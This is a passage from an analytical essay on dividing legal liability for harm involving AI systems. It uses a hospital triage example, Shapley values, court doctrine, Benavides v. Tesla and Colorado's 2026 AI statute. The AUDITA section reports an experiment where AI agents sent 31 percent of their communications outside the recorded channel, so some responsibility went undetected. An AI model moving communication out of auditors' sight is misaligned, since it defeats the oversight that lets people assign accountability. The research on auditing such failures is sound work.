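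A degree of blame can also be used to set damages. In another of their examples, a farmer's insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 percent, and the neighbour catches one that costs $300. The farmer's degree of blame is 1/3, so damages might be set at $100. That fraction is the probability of causation, (30 − 20) / 30, so here the formula gives the same result as proportional damages.

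### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how groups can share gains and costs. In *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) apply it to wrongdoers who have jointly caused damage. For every possible group of wrongdoers, they ask how much damage would have occurred if only that group had acted wrongfully. A wrongdoer's marginal contribution to a group is the damage the group would cause with that wrongdoer minus the damage it would cause without them.

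A party's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join a group one at a time. These orders are hypothetical and unrelated to when the parties acted. Four parties can join in 24 orders, and in each order one party's joining completes the set of faults needed for the injury.

| Clinician's place in the order | Number of orders | Who completes the harm |
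|---|---|---|
| First or second | 12 | The upstream party that arrives third (4 orders each) |
| Third | 6 | The clinician |
| Fourth | 6 | The clinician |

The clinician completes the harm in 12 of the 24 orders and each upstream party in 4.

| Party | k | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value | Shapley share of $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset builder | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | $166,667 |
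| Developer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | $166,667 |
| Hospital | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | $166,667 |
| Clinician | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | $500,000 |
| Total | | 2 1/2 | 1 | $1,000,000 (rounded) |

Shapley values add up to one because exactly one party completes the harm in each order. Degrees of responsibility need not add up to one, since several parties can be decisive at once. If it takes two rocks to break a bottle and two people throw one each, both have a degree of responsibility of 1. A court that treated these numbers as shares would collect the full price of the bottle from each of them. In the triage example, a court could divide each party's number by the total of 2 1/2, giving the clinician 40 percent and the others 20 percent each, but nothing in the definition justifies that step.

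There is also an economic argument for the Shapley value. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) shows that the but-for test can leave several parties careless because each expects the others' carelessness to excuse its own. This could happen with the three upstream parties in the triage example. Under the Shapley value, the dataset builder would save $166,667 by labelling the data correctly, even if everyone else stayed careless.

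Lando and Schweizer find that the NESS test also gives people the right incentives when they act simultaneously. They prefer the Shapley value partly because it can account for a fault that accidentally does some good. In their example, a doctor prescribes the wrong drug and a nurse forgets to give it, which saves the patient's life but leaves the illness untreated. Their incentive result is less certain for an AI supply chain, because a hospital may choose its settings long after the developer releases the model.

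### Where the numbers mislead

Both the degree of responsibility and the Shapley value give the clinician the largest number, because reading the chart would have prevented the harm under any combination of upstream faults. Neither formula accounts for what the clinician could have known, so a clinician who reasonably trusted the tool would get the same number as one who had just read a memo about its faults. Any final human check that works this well will also get the largest number, so the formulas can turn the person who performs it into a liability sink.

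More faults upstream raise the clinician's share. If the hospital had kept the recommended threshold, the other three faults would all have been necessary, and each party's Shapley value would have been 1/3. The hospital's fault raises the clinician's share to 1/2. If there were nine upstream faults and any two were enough to block the alert, the clinician's share would be 4/5. I see no good reason for a clinician to owe more because other people made more mistakes.

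The results also depend on how the modeler sets up the model. Halpern, who calls the 1/(k + 1) formula "naive", gives the example of two voters who control blocks of eight and three votes and support the same candidate. If neither can split a block, only the larger block is a cause of the victory. If both can, the voter with three votes gets 1/2, and would still get 1/2 with only one vote if the other voter had 1,000.

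Grouping the parties differently changes the Shapley values in the triage example too:

| Contributors in the model | Dataset builder | Developer | Hospital | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate parties | 17% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Dataset builder and developer as one company | 50% (both together) | | 0% | 50% |
| Each of the 1,200 labellers separately | 26% (all labellers) | 24% | 11% | 39% |

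If one company supplied both the labels and the update, its two faults would be enough to block the alert, so the hospital's share would fall to zero even though the hospital did nothing differently. Counting the labellers separately lowers the clinician's share by 11 percentage points. The degree of responsibility is just as sensitive to how the parties are grouped. Each labeller gets 1/201, because 200 other changes are needed to make that person's errors decisive (repairing the update and correcting the work of 199 other labellers). Together, the labellers' numbers add up to almost 6, compared with 1/2 for the dataset builder as a single party.

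Chockler and Halpern suggest giving larger contributors more weight. They imagine one person leaving 900 pounds of garbage on a porch that can hold only 999, and another person leaving 100. Neither load would have broken the porch alone, so both were necessary, and each person's degree of responsibility is 1 with or without the weights.

The Shapley value can give the same share to contributors who played different causal roles. Ferey and Dehez describe a pond in which 75 units of a chemical kill the fish. One firm pours in 50 units and two others pour in 30 each, so the first firm's chemical is necessary but not sufficient to kill the fish. They also describe a bridge that collapses under a train if it carries at least six extra units of weight. One person adds six units and two others add three each, so the first person's weight is sufficient but not necessary. The largest contributor gets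 2/3 in both cases, although only the firm needed someone else's contribution to cause the damage.

Neither formula depends on whether anyone breached a duty. If the hospital had raised its threshold on sound medical advice, the setting would have had the same effect and received the same number. Ferey and Dehez include only wrongdoers in their calculations, but a small slip and a reckless decision still get equal shares if their effects are equal.

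Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to Share Joint Liability*, use a weighted Shapley value to divide damage by both causation and degree of misconduct. Their 2016 paper, *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, presents this method as the counterpart of the third Restatement's two steps, which divide damages first by causation and then by responsibility. They developed the method mainly for wrongdoers who act one after another and each add to the damage.

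The weighted formula can give odd results when faults are redundant. If every triage party has a weight of 1, the developer's share is 17 percent. Doubling the developer's weight raises its share to 20 percent, but a weight of 10 lowers it to 13 percent. A heavier weight tends to put a party later in the imaginary orders, when the other faults may already have been enough to cause the harm. A court that raised the developer's weight to punish its recklessness could therefore reduce the amount the developer pays.

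### Adding what the agent believed

Beckers's account of moral responsibility uses the definition of causation he developed to deal with the assassin who does not shoot. In this account, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it controlled its action, the action caused the outcome, and it believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. The agent meets the belief condition if it thought another action would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to be its cause.

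Beckers needs both versions because earlier accounts excuse people who seem plainly responsible. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner ask only whether the agent could have made the outcome less likely. If every member of a firing squad is certain that the others will shoot, none of them could have made the death less likely, so nobody is responsible under this test. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees ask whether the agent could have made itself less likely to cause the outcome. Beckers describes an assassin who flips a switch that makes an explosion certain, when he thought there was a 60 percent chance of one anyway. Because of the wiring, flipping the switch lowers the probability that his own choice causes the explosion from 60 to 40 percent, so their test would excuse him.

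Beckers calculates a degree of responsibility for agents who meet all the conditions by adding two quantities. The first is how much the agent thought its action raised the probability of the outcome, compared with the best alternative. The second is how much the action raised the probability that the agent would cause the outcome, multiplied by a weight whose value he does not specify.

This example assumes that all four triage parties count as causes, which under Beckers's definition depends on the model, and it ignores the part about causing the outcome. If the developer believed that skipping the tests raised a patient's chance of injury from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, its degree of responsibility is 0.005. If the clinician believed that leaving the chart unread raised that chance from zero to 0.2 percent, the clinician's degree is 0.002. The developer now ranks above the clinician, which seems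 fairer if the developer knew more about the danger.

Under Beckers's account, a developer that ran no tests and sincerely thought its update harmless would score zero. Courts applying negligence law avoid rewarding such ignorance by asking what a careful developer would have known. The account also leaves out responsibility that comes with a role, such as a captain's responsibility for a ship. Beckers designed it partly for AI systems to use when choosing their own actions, and it suits that purpose better than dividing damages.

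### AUDITA

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents software that puts duties back into the calculation. AUDITA is used to investigate failures in groups of AI agents, robots and human supervisors. Every message between them carries its author's digital signature, a list of the earlier messages it responds to, and the effect its author intended. A sealed record makes later tampering visible. The operator defines the harm, such as a robot coming too close to a worker, and registers each participant's duties.

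AUDITA then applies a two-stage test. The first stage keeps only the commands whose intended effect happened and contributed to the harm. A command to move a robot that was already locked would fail this stage. The second stage uses a version of Chockler and Halpern's formula to grade the remaining commands and any required action that nobody took. Before reporting a cause, the software reruns the incident without it to check that the risk of harm falls. A participant is culpable only if it breached a duty and contributed to the harm.

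Du and Chen tested AUDITA on language models that solved school mathematics problems together. Each team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the solvers' answers, and a verifier. In 138 of 145 failures, both a solver and the aggregator were responsible, so any method that named only one culprit missed the other. They also simulated robot accidents using five causal structures based on 42 public accident records. They measured each method's error as the total gap between its numbers and the correct ones.

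| Method | Error on mathematics failures | Average error on simulated accidents |
|---|---|---|
| AUDITA with the correct answer available | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| AUDITA without the correct answer | 0.159 | Not reported |
| AUDITA without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Changing one thing at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Language model as judge, reading the whole log at once | 0.589 | 0.303 |

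AUDITA assigned no blame in any of 300 simulated accidents that had no culprit. The language models used as judges named someone every time, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "NONE".

The correct answers come from combining Chockler and Halpern's definition with the registered duties, and AUDITA calculates its answers the same way. Its perfect score therefore shows only that the software applies the definition accurately, not that a court should adopt it. The Shapley value does worse than AUDITA partly because it measures something else, but it still had a lower error in the mathematics test with the smallest language model (0.041 against 0.111).

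When Du and Chen changed only the standard of conduct and kept the causal facts the same, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8 percent of cases. Much of the power to decide who is culpable therefore lies with whoever writes the list of duties, which may be the company that operates the robots.

The method also needs an unusually complete record. When the agents in one experiment sent 31 percent of their communications outside the recorded channel, 15.7 percent of the responsibility went undetected. On 184 ordinary logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of the method identified the right agent 41 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best language model judge. Computing time doubles with each additional suspect and passes one second at about eight suspects.

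AUDITA would be of limited use in the triage example. It could record the score, the missing alert and the clinician's failure to read the chart. But the labellers made their mistakes before the tool ran, and they sent no messages that AUDITA could record. AUDITA also grades the participants in an incident, such as AI agents, rather than the companies behind them.

### What a court could do with the numbers

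Du and Chen offer AUDITA's findings as an input to legal judgment, not as a division of liability, and the other formulas should be used the same way. An expert could use a structural causal model to answer a defendant that says its fault made no difference. The list of 16 combinations shows exactly when the hospital's threshold mattered, and a judge can check it without accepting any formula for assigning shares.

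The Shapley value could be more useful after the patient has been paid, when the defendants are disputing how much each of them owes. Ferey and Dehez propose it as a benchmark for cases where one defendant has compensated the victim and wants the others to pay their share. *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) proposes it for companies that owe compensation for fixing prices together. The paper sets out conditions for a fair division, such as that the result should not depend on whether sales are measured in tons or kilograms, and shows that only the Shapley value meets them all. The method suits price-fixing because economists can estimate what customers would have paid if fewer companies had taken part. It will suit AI cases when an expert can rerun the system with each combination of faults and the defendants were about equally careless.

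Even then, the expert should have to justify the choice of contributors and show how the results change under other reasonable choices. The triage hospital is responsible for both its own threshold and its clinician's omission, so it would pay about $667,000 if the expert calculated Shapley values for four separate parties. If the expert counted each labeller separately, the hospital would pay $500,000, even though nobody's conduct had changed.

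## How courts and statutes set the percentages

When dividing damages, an American jury or an English judge hears how each party behaved and how its conduct led to the injury, then chooses percentages under fairly loose legal guidance rather than calculating Shapley values. This lets a court consider recklessness, ignorance and haste, which most of the formulas leave out, but nobody can check the percentages by recalculating them.

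### Separating the parts that have separate causes

Before anyone sets percentages, the court separates out any part of the harm that only some of the parties caused. Schachtman Law quotes an example from the second American Restatement in which two people shoot the claimant at the same moment, one in the arm and the other in the leg. Although the claimant is in hospital with both wounds, each shooter is liable only for the wound he caused.

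Damage by AI agents can often be divided according to which agent caused each part. Suppose a sales firm's agent deletes 6,000 customer records, a billing firm's agent deletes 2,000 others, and each record costs $10 to restore. The sales firm owes $60,000 and the billing firm owes $20,000, so a court doesn't need to set percentages.

Harm that builds up over time is harder to split, but courts will accept an estimate. In the English case *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984), shipyard workers gradually lost their hearing, but their employers were negligent only during the later years. The judge awarded damages only for the hearing loss from those years, although nobody could measure it exactly. Similarly, if a bank's pricing tool overcharges a borrower for 24 months and a developer's faulty update arrives in month 13, the developer did not cause the first year's loss.

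In the triage example, suppose a porter had also dropped the patient, whose broken wrist cost another $40,000. The hospital alone would be liable for the wrist, and the four parties would still have to share liability for the $1,000,000 injury.

### What the percentages are supposed to reflect

Section 8 of the American Restatement's volume on apportionment (2000) lists two factors for setting the percentages. One is the nature of each person's risky conduct, including whether the person knew about the risk, was indifferent to it or intended the harm. The other is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. According to the official comments, a connection can be weak because it is indirect, because of when the conduct took place, or because the harm differs from the risk the conduct created.

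The Restatement rightly avoids the phrase "shares of causation". If the triage patient's injury is indivisible, the developer was a cause of all of it. Its 30 percent share measures its responsibility compared with that of the others, not a part of the injury that it alone caused.

The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law from 1977, has similar factors. Under its comments, courts should consider how many people the conduct endangered, what the person was trying to achieve, and whether an emergency forced a quick decision. A clinician with 40 patients waiting could rely on the emergency factor, unlike a developer with three months to test an update.

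English law leaves more to the judge. The Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945 reduces a careless claimant's damages by whatever amount the court thinks "just and equitable", having regard to the claimant's share in the responsibility. The Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 applies the same test to dividing liability between defendants. Judges assess responsibility by considering blameworthiness and "causative potency", meaning how strongly the conduct contributed to the damage. A driver and a pedestrian may be equally inattentive, but the driver usually gets the larger share because a car can do much more damage.

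*Jackson v Murray* (2015), a Scottish case decided by the UK Supreme Court, shows how far judges can differ. A 13-year-old girl got off a school minibus and stepped from behind it into the path of a car whose driver had not slowed down. The trial judge put 90 percent of the responsibility on the girl. The appeal court reduced this to 70 percent, and the Supreme Court reduced it to 50 percent by three votes to two. On a loss of $1,000,000, she would have recovered $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 respectively. Lord Reed acknowledged that no apportionment can be shown to be correct, which is why appeal courts normally interfere only when a judge has gone outside the range of reasonable answers.

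Judges can make apportionment more consistent by setting standard percentages for faults that recur. In *Froom v Butcher* (1976), the English Court of Appeal set standard reductions in damages for people who did not wear a seat belt: 25 percent if the belt would have prevented the injury altogether, and 15 percent if it would have made the injury a good deal less severe. Courts could eventually do the same for common AI faults, such as not checking a chatbot's answer, but too few cases have reached judgment.

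If the injured person was also careless, English courts first compare that person's conduct with the defendants' conduct as a whole, then divide the remaining responsibility between the defendants. In *Fitzgerald v Lane* (1989), two drivers hit a pedestrian who had crossed against a red light. The trial judge thought all three equally to blame and awarded the pedestrian two-thirds of his loss. The House of Lords held that the judge should have compared the pedestrian's conduct with that of the drivers together, and agreed that the pedestrian should receive half. Many American states instead divide 100 percent of the responsibility among everyone at once, including the claimant. An AI company therefore gains less in England from adding more defendants, because their number does not in itself change what the claimant receives.

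### Comparing a defective product with a careless person

In *Daly v General Motors* (1978), the California Supreme Court allowed juries to divide responsibility by percentage in strict liability cases, even though the claimant need not show that the maker did anything careless. A driver had died after his car door opened in a crash, and there was evidence that he had been drinking and was not wearing his seat belt. The court admitted that a product defect and a person's negligence are, in theory, too different to compare. But it reasoned that juries could manage the comparison and that the alternative was to ignore the driver's conduct.

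The same court applied this reasoning to two defendants in *Safeway Stores v Nest-Kart* (1978), where a shopping cart broke and injured a customer. The supermarket was both negligent and strictly liable, while the cart's maker was only strictly liable. The jury assigned 80 percent of the responsibility to the supermarket and 20 percent to the maker, and the court upheld that division.

Strict liability therefore makes it easier to hold an AI developer liable, but evidence of care still matters when the court divides responsibility. The triage patient could win a product claim without proving that the developer should have tested its update. The other defendants would still want to prove the failure to test, because a developer that skipped its tests deserves a larger share than one whose careful tests missed the fault.

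### Who appears on the verdict form

An American jury usually answers a list of written questions. Trellis' *Special Verdict Form* comes from the suit over the death of Walter Huang, who was driving a Tesla Model X. On the product claim, jurors first decide whether the car was less safe than an ordinary consumer would have expected, including when drivers misused it in a foreseeable way. They then decide whether the design was a substantial factor in his death, and only after that whether Huang himself was negligent. This order keeps a driver's carelessness from determining whether the car was defective.

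The form may also list people who are not defendants. In *Fabre v Marin* (1993), a woman was injured in her husband's car, and the jury blamed her husband and another driver equally. She could not sue her husband, but the Florida Supreme Court still held the other driver liable for only half of the damages for pain and suffering. Florida lawyers now use "Fabre defendant" for an absent party to whom the jury may assign a share. A defendant who wants such a party on the form must name it and prove its fault. A hospital could therefore try to put a foreign dataset builder on the form even if the patient had no practical way to sue the builder.

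Courts can also assign a share of responsibility to a party that has already settled. In *McDermott v AmClyde* (1994), a shipping case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the remaining defendants should pay their own percentages of the damages regardless of the settlement amount. The loss was $2.1 million, so a crane maker with a 32 percent share owed $672,000. Under this rule, a claimant who settles with a party for less than that party's eventual share of the damages loses the difference. Some states instead subtract the settlement from the total damages.

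The AI system itself is never assigned a share because, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) note, it cannot bear legally relevant fault. Jurors who think "the algorithm" was 40 percent to blame must assign that 40 percent to people and companies. This is sensible because nobody would pay a share assigned to software.

### Adding an employee's share to the employer's

An employer may have two shares of responsibility, one for its own carelessness and one for an employee's. The Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021) shows how they combine. Tina Johnson's employer, PJB, had given her a car. Her husband Cleveland, who had no licence, drove it and hit a pedestrian, Keith Spencer. According to Midpage's *Spencer, K. v. Johnson, C*, PJB had not independently checked Tina's background and did little to monitor how staff used its vehicles. The jury assigned 36 percent to Cleveland, 19 percent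 to Tina and 45 percent to PJB, and awarded about $12.98 million.

The trial judge ordered PJB to pay only its own 45 percent, or about $5.8 million. Spencer argued that PJB was also liable for Tina's share, which would bring its total to 64 percent. In Pennsylvania, a defendant with at least 60 percent of the fault can owe the entire award. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *A Fair Interpretation* reports that the trial judge refused to combine the shares because the jury had not specifically found PJB vicariously liable.

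The Superior Court disagreed. Bordas & Bordas' *Pennsylvania's Fair Share Act* explains that Tina had been acting within the scope of her employment, so PJB was liable for her negligence and the trial judge should have changed the verdict. Cleveland's 36 percent was not added to PJB's share because he did not work for PJB. In May 2021, the court declined to rehear the case (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2021).

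Under this decision, a company that deploys AI may look like a minority contributor on the verdict form and still cross a legal threshold once the court adds the share assigned to the employee who relied on the tool. This is a good reason to give jurors separate lines for the company and the employee, because a single figure for "the hospital and its staff" would not show how much of the blame belongs to the hospital's policies.

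### Benavides v. Tesla

The clearest American example of a jury dividing responsibility between the maker and the user of an automated system concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the facts, most of which the parties accepted.

George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that type of road, but McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not sound a warning about the obstacles or apply its emergency brakes.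 McGee drove through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured.

The evidence against McGee was strong. He told the emergency operator that he had not been looking, and he admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. He also knew that he was responsible for stopping at signs and could not leave it to the car.

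The evidence against Tesla concerned misuse it had allowed before the crash. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He frequently pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his access. Tesla also warned drivers in its manual to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but its software let them use it on roads like the one where McGee crashed.

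Wood Smith Henning & Berman's *Benavides v. Tesla* reports that the judge dismissed the claims for a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation before trial, and the jury considered the design and the warnings. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, the claimants said the car should have had three more features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

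In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. McGee was not a defendant, because he had already settled a separate suit, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes. Hanson Bridgett (2025) gives the compensation for each side of the family tragedy, from which Tesla's part follows:

| | Full amount | Tesla's part |
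|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Total compensation | $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | | $242.6 million |

McGee's 67 percent came to about $86 million, but the claimants had already settled their claim against him. Punitive damages punish a defendant instead of compensating the claimant, so the jury awarded them against Tesla alone and did not divide them.

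Juries do not give reasons, but the Restatement's two factors make the split understandable. McGee's lapse came last, and he could have prevented the crash by looking up. Tesla made its decisions much earlier, but it had far more information about how drivers misuse Autopilot than any one driver had.

Tesla (2025) argued in its post-trial motion that McGee was the sole cause, that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator, and that the claimants' experts were guessing when they said different features or warnings would have changed his behaviour. The accelerator argument is a serious answer to the claim about emergency braking, but it is less persuasive against the claim that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on that road or taken it away from a driver with 23 strikeouts. The dispute over that second claim is whether McGee would have driven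 more attentively without Autopilot, and one of the claimants' experts conceded that she could not be certain.

The user's conduct can also leave a maker with no share of the blame. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. The driver had been drinking, and the jury put no blame on Tesla. If McGee had been the injured person suing Tesla, his 67 percent share would have barred him from recovering anything in most states.

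On 20 February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, concluding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending that summer.

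On appeal, Tesla and the three states say that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation Tesla itself owes, or about $128 million. A cap of three times the full compensation would be $387 million and would not reduce the award. If Tesla is right, each percentage point of responsibility changes what it owes by $1.29 million in compensation and another $3.87 million in punitive damages.

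### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

Section 6-1-1707 of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) sets out how courts should divide responsibility for AI in discrimination claims. It covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. The automated tool must have "materially influenced" the decision, meaning its output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome.

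The section applies when someone brings a claim under Colorado's existing antidiscrimination laws, and it does not create a new right to sue. It has four main rules.

1. The court divides fault between developers and deployers according to their relative fault for the violation. It cannot give the claimant a share unless existing law already allows one.
2. A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. The deployer remains liable for its own acts and omissions.
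3. Nothing in the section creates joint and several liability, except to the extent that existing law permits it.
4. A contract cannot make one party cover the other's liability for its own discriminatory acts or omissions. Such a promise, called an indemnity clause, is void, although both parties may still buy insurance.

The third rule only prevents courts from treating the statutory section as a new source of joint and several liability. If another Colorado law already makes two defendants jointly liable, that law continues to apply. Two law firms overstate the rule. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says that the law rules out joint and several liability, and Davis Polk (2026) says that liability is not joint and several.

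Precise contracts help developers under the intended-use rule, but the rule also covers material outside the contract. If the contract forbids using a tool to reject applicants while the sales website advertises "automatic rejection", the claimant can cite the website. Despite the ban on indemnity, a developer can still enforce an indemnity clause if the deployer used the tool for an unintended purpose and the developer had given the deployer the documents the law requires, including known limitations and instructions for use.

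The statute does not define "relative fault". A judge will probably borrow the usual factors, although some discrimination claims, like product claims, do not require intent to harm or carelessness.

### Whether a dataset builder counts as a developer

Colorado's definition of a developer includes anyone doing business in the state who develops a component designed, marketed or contracted for use in a covered tool. It excludes a supplier whose component ends up in such a tool without the supplier's actual knowledge, and an earlier developer if an unrelated company changes what the system is for.

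The definition does not mention datasets. It fits a company that labels 50,000 past job applications specifically for a hiring tool reasonably well, since the company designs the dataset for that tool and knows the dataset will be used in it, but it does not fit a company that publishes a general collection of web text. Product liability law makes much the same distinction between made-to-order components and raw materials.

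A dataset builder would have two arguments that it is not a developer. The statute separately requires developers to describe the categories of data used to train a tool, which suggests that data is something a developer uses, not a component of the tool. The intended-use rule also refers to "the developer's covered" tool, and a labelling company has no tool of its own. Neither argument is conclusive, because the legislature clearly meant to include some suppliers who do not sell a finished system. Until a court rules on the point, a company that sells labels for hiring, lending or insurance tools in Colorado cannot rule out being assigned a share of responsibility.

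### A hiring tool in Colorado

Suppose an employer in Denver rejects a 56-year-old applicant in March 2027, and a court finds age discrimination and a loss of $100,000. A dataset builder had marked long careers as "overqualified" when labelling past applications for the employer's AI hiring tool. The developer never compared the tool's scores for older and younger applicants. The employer rejected everyone who scored below a cut-off without looking at their applications.

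The tool materially influenced the decision, and the developer sold it for hiring, so both the developer and the employer can be liable. The dataset builder can also be liable if the labels count as a component. A court might assign 50 percent to the employer, 35 percent to the developer and 15 percent to the dataset builder, because the employer made the decision and gave up any human check, and the developer was best placed to discover the pattern. A contract clause requiring the employer to cover all discrimination claims against the developer would have shifted the developer's $35,000 share to the employer, but Colorado's law makes such a clause void.

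If the employer had bought the tool to schedule shifts, and nobody had sold or configured it for hiring, the developer would owe nothing under this section, and the employer could not use the developer's poor testing to reduce its own share.

The best-known dispute of this kind is *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's screening software and that all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies that its software discriminates and says its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed part of the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated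 their traditional job of screening applicants to Workday.

In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. That order did not decide whether the software discriminates, and the court had not divided any responsibility between Workday and its customers. Colorado's section would not govern Mobley's federal claims or his earlier applications. Federal law may also give a defendant that has paid no way to recover part of the money from others who were responsible. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let an airline that had paid for sex discrimination recover part of the money from the unions that had negotiated the unequal wages. An employer held liable under the same federal statutes would have the same difficulty recovering money from a software company, unless their contract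 gave the employer a right to be repaid.

### Shares for the triage example

Under the Restatement's factors, a reasonable division would be 10 percent for the dataset builder, 30 percent for the developer, 40 percent for the hospital and 20 percent for the clinician. These figures are illustrative, and another careful jury could easily differ by 10 points on any of them.

The dataset builder and the developer each took 12 points off the score, but the developer's share should be considerably larger because its conduct was worse. Some mislabelling is likely in any large set of records, and the developer had a chance to catch it. The developer chose to release an update to a medical tool without testing it, despite the obvious danger to seriously ill patients.

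The hospital deserves the largest share because it knowingly moved away from the recommended threshold, had undertaken to care for the patient, and could have used its own records to check how many sick patients the new setting would miss. It deserves this share even though it took up only 10 points of the margin and the tool allowed the setting it chose. It is reasonable to argue that the developer should have an equal share, especially if its manual did not explain the danger of a higher threshold.

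The clinician has the strongest causal connection, which is why the clinician's share under the Shapley value was half. The lower share of 20 percent reflects that the lapse was a single oversight and that the clinician was using a tool meant to catch such oversights. Because the clinician is an employee, the hospital is liable for the clinician's 20 percent as well as its own 40 percent, a total of 60 percent, or $600,000. If the clinician worked for an independent agency, the hospital might be liable for only its own 40 percent.

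New evidence could change the figures a lot. In the table, one party's share changes and the other three keep their original proportions to one another.

| Evidence | Dataset builder | Developer | Hospital | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| The developer had seen a failed test of the update | 7% | 50% | 29% | 14% |
| The dataset builder had hidden a failed quality check | 30% | 23% | 31% | 16% |
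| The hospital had raised the threshold after a sound clinical review | 17% | 50% | 0% | 33% |
| The clinician had been told that morning not to trust the tool | 7% | 21% | 27% | 45% |

If the hospital had reviewed the tool properly, it would not have been careless and its own share would be zero, but it would still have to pay the clinician's 33 percent. If the hospital had warned the clinician not to trust the tool, its own share would fall further than the table shows, but the total it has to pay would still rise from 60 to about 70 percent.

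## Who pays when one party cannot

A jury's percentages determine what each party owes, but one of them may be unable to pay. Suppose the developer in the triage example is a start-up that becomes insolvent after the verdict and pays nothing. Its 30 percent share of the patient's loss is $300,000. The dataset builder owes 10 percent, and the hospital owes 60 percent because it is liable for the clinician's 20 percent as well as its own 40. Either the patient or one of the other careless parties has to bear the unpaid $300,000.

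### Dividing an insolvent party's share

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own percentage. The patient collects $100,000 from the dataset builder and $600,000 from the hospital, for a total of $700,000, and cannot recover the insolvent developer's share. Florida applies this rule to most negligence claims, so Tesla owed only 33 percent of the compensation in *Benavides*.

Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $1,000,000 from the hospital. The hospital can then recover $100,000 from the dataset builder through a contribution claim, so it ends up paying $900,000. English courts apply this rule when several defendants are liable for the same damage, and some American states do too.

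The patient could instead collect everything from the dataset builder, which would then recover $600,000 from the hospital and end up paying $400,000, four times its share. Unless the law adjusts the contribution claims, the defendant the patient pursues bears the developer's share.

Proportional reallocation removes that element of luck. Under the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a party can ask the judge, normally within a year of the judgment, to divide an uncollectable share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. The dataset builder is 10 percent at fault and the hospital 60 percent, so the dataset builder takes one-seventh of the uncollectable $300,000 and the hospital takes six-sevenths. Their totals become $142,857 and $857,143.

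A careless claimant also bears part of the reallocated share. If the jury had assigned 20 percent to the patient for not mentioning a symptom, and only 40 percent to the hospital and clinician together, the patient would bear two-sevenths of the developer's share and collect $714,286. The patient would collect $500,000 under several liability and $800,000 under joint and several liability.

Nguyen and colleagues note that many American states compromise by making a defendant liable for the whole loss only if its share of responsibility reaches a threshold, most commonly 50 or 51 percent. With a 50 percent threshold, only the hospital is liable for the whole loss.

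| Rule | Dataset builder finally pays | Hospital finally pays | Patient goes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $100,000 | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| Joint and several, patient collects from the hospital | $100,000 | $900,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several, patient collects from the dataset builder | $400,000 | $600,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several, with reallocation | $142,857 | $857,143 | $0 |
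| 50 percent threshold | $100,000 | $900,000 | $0 |

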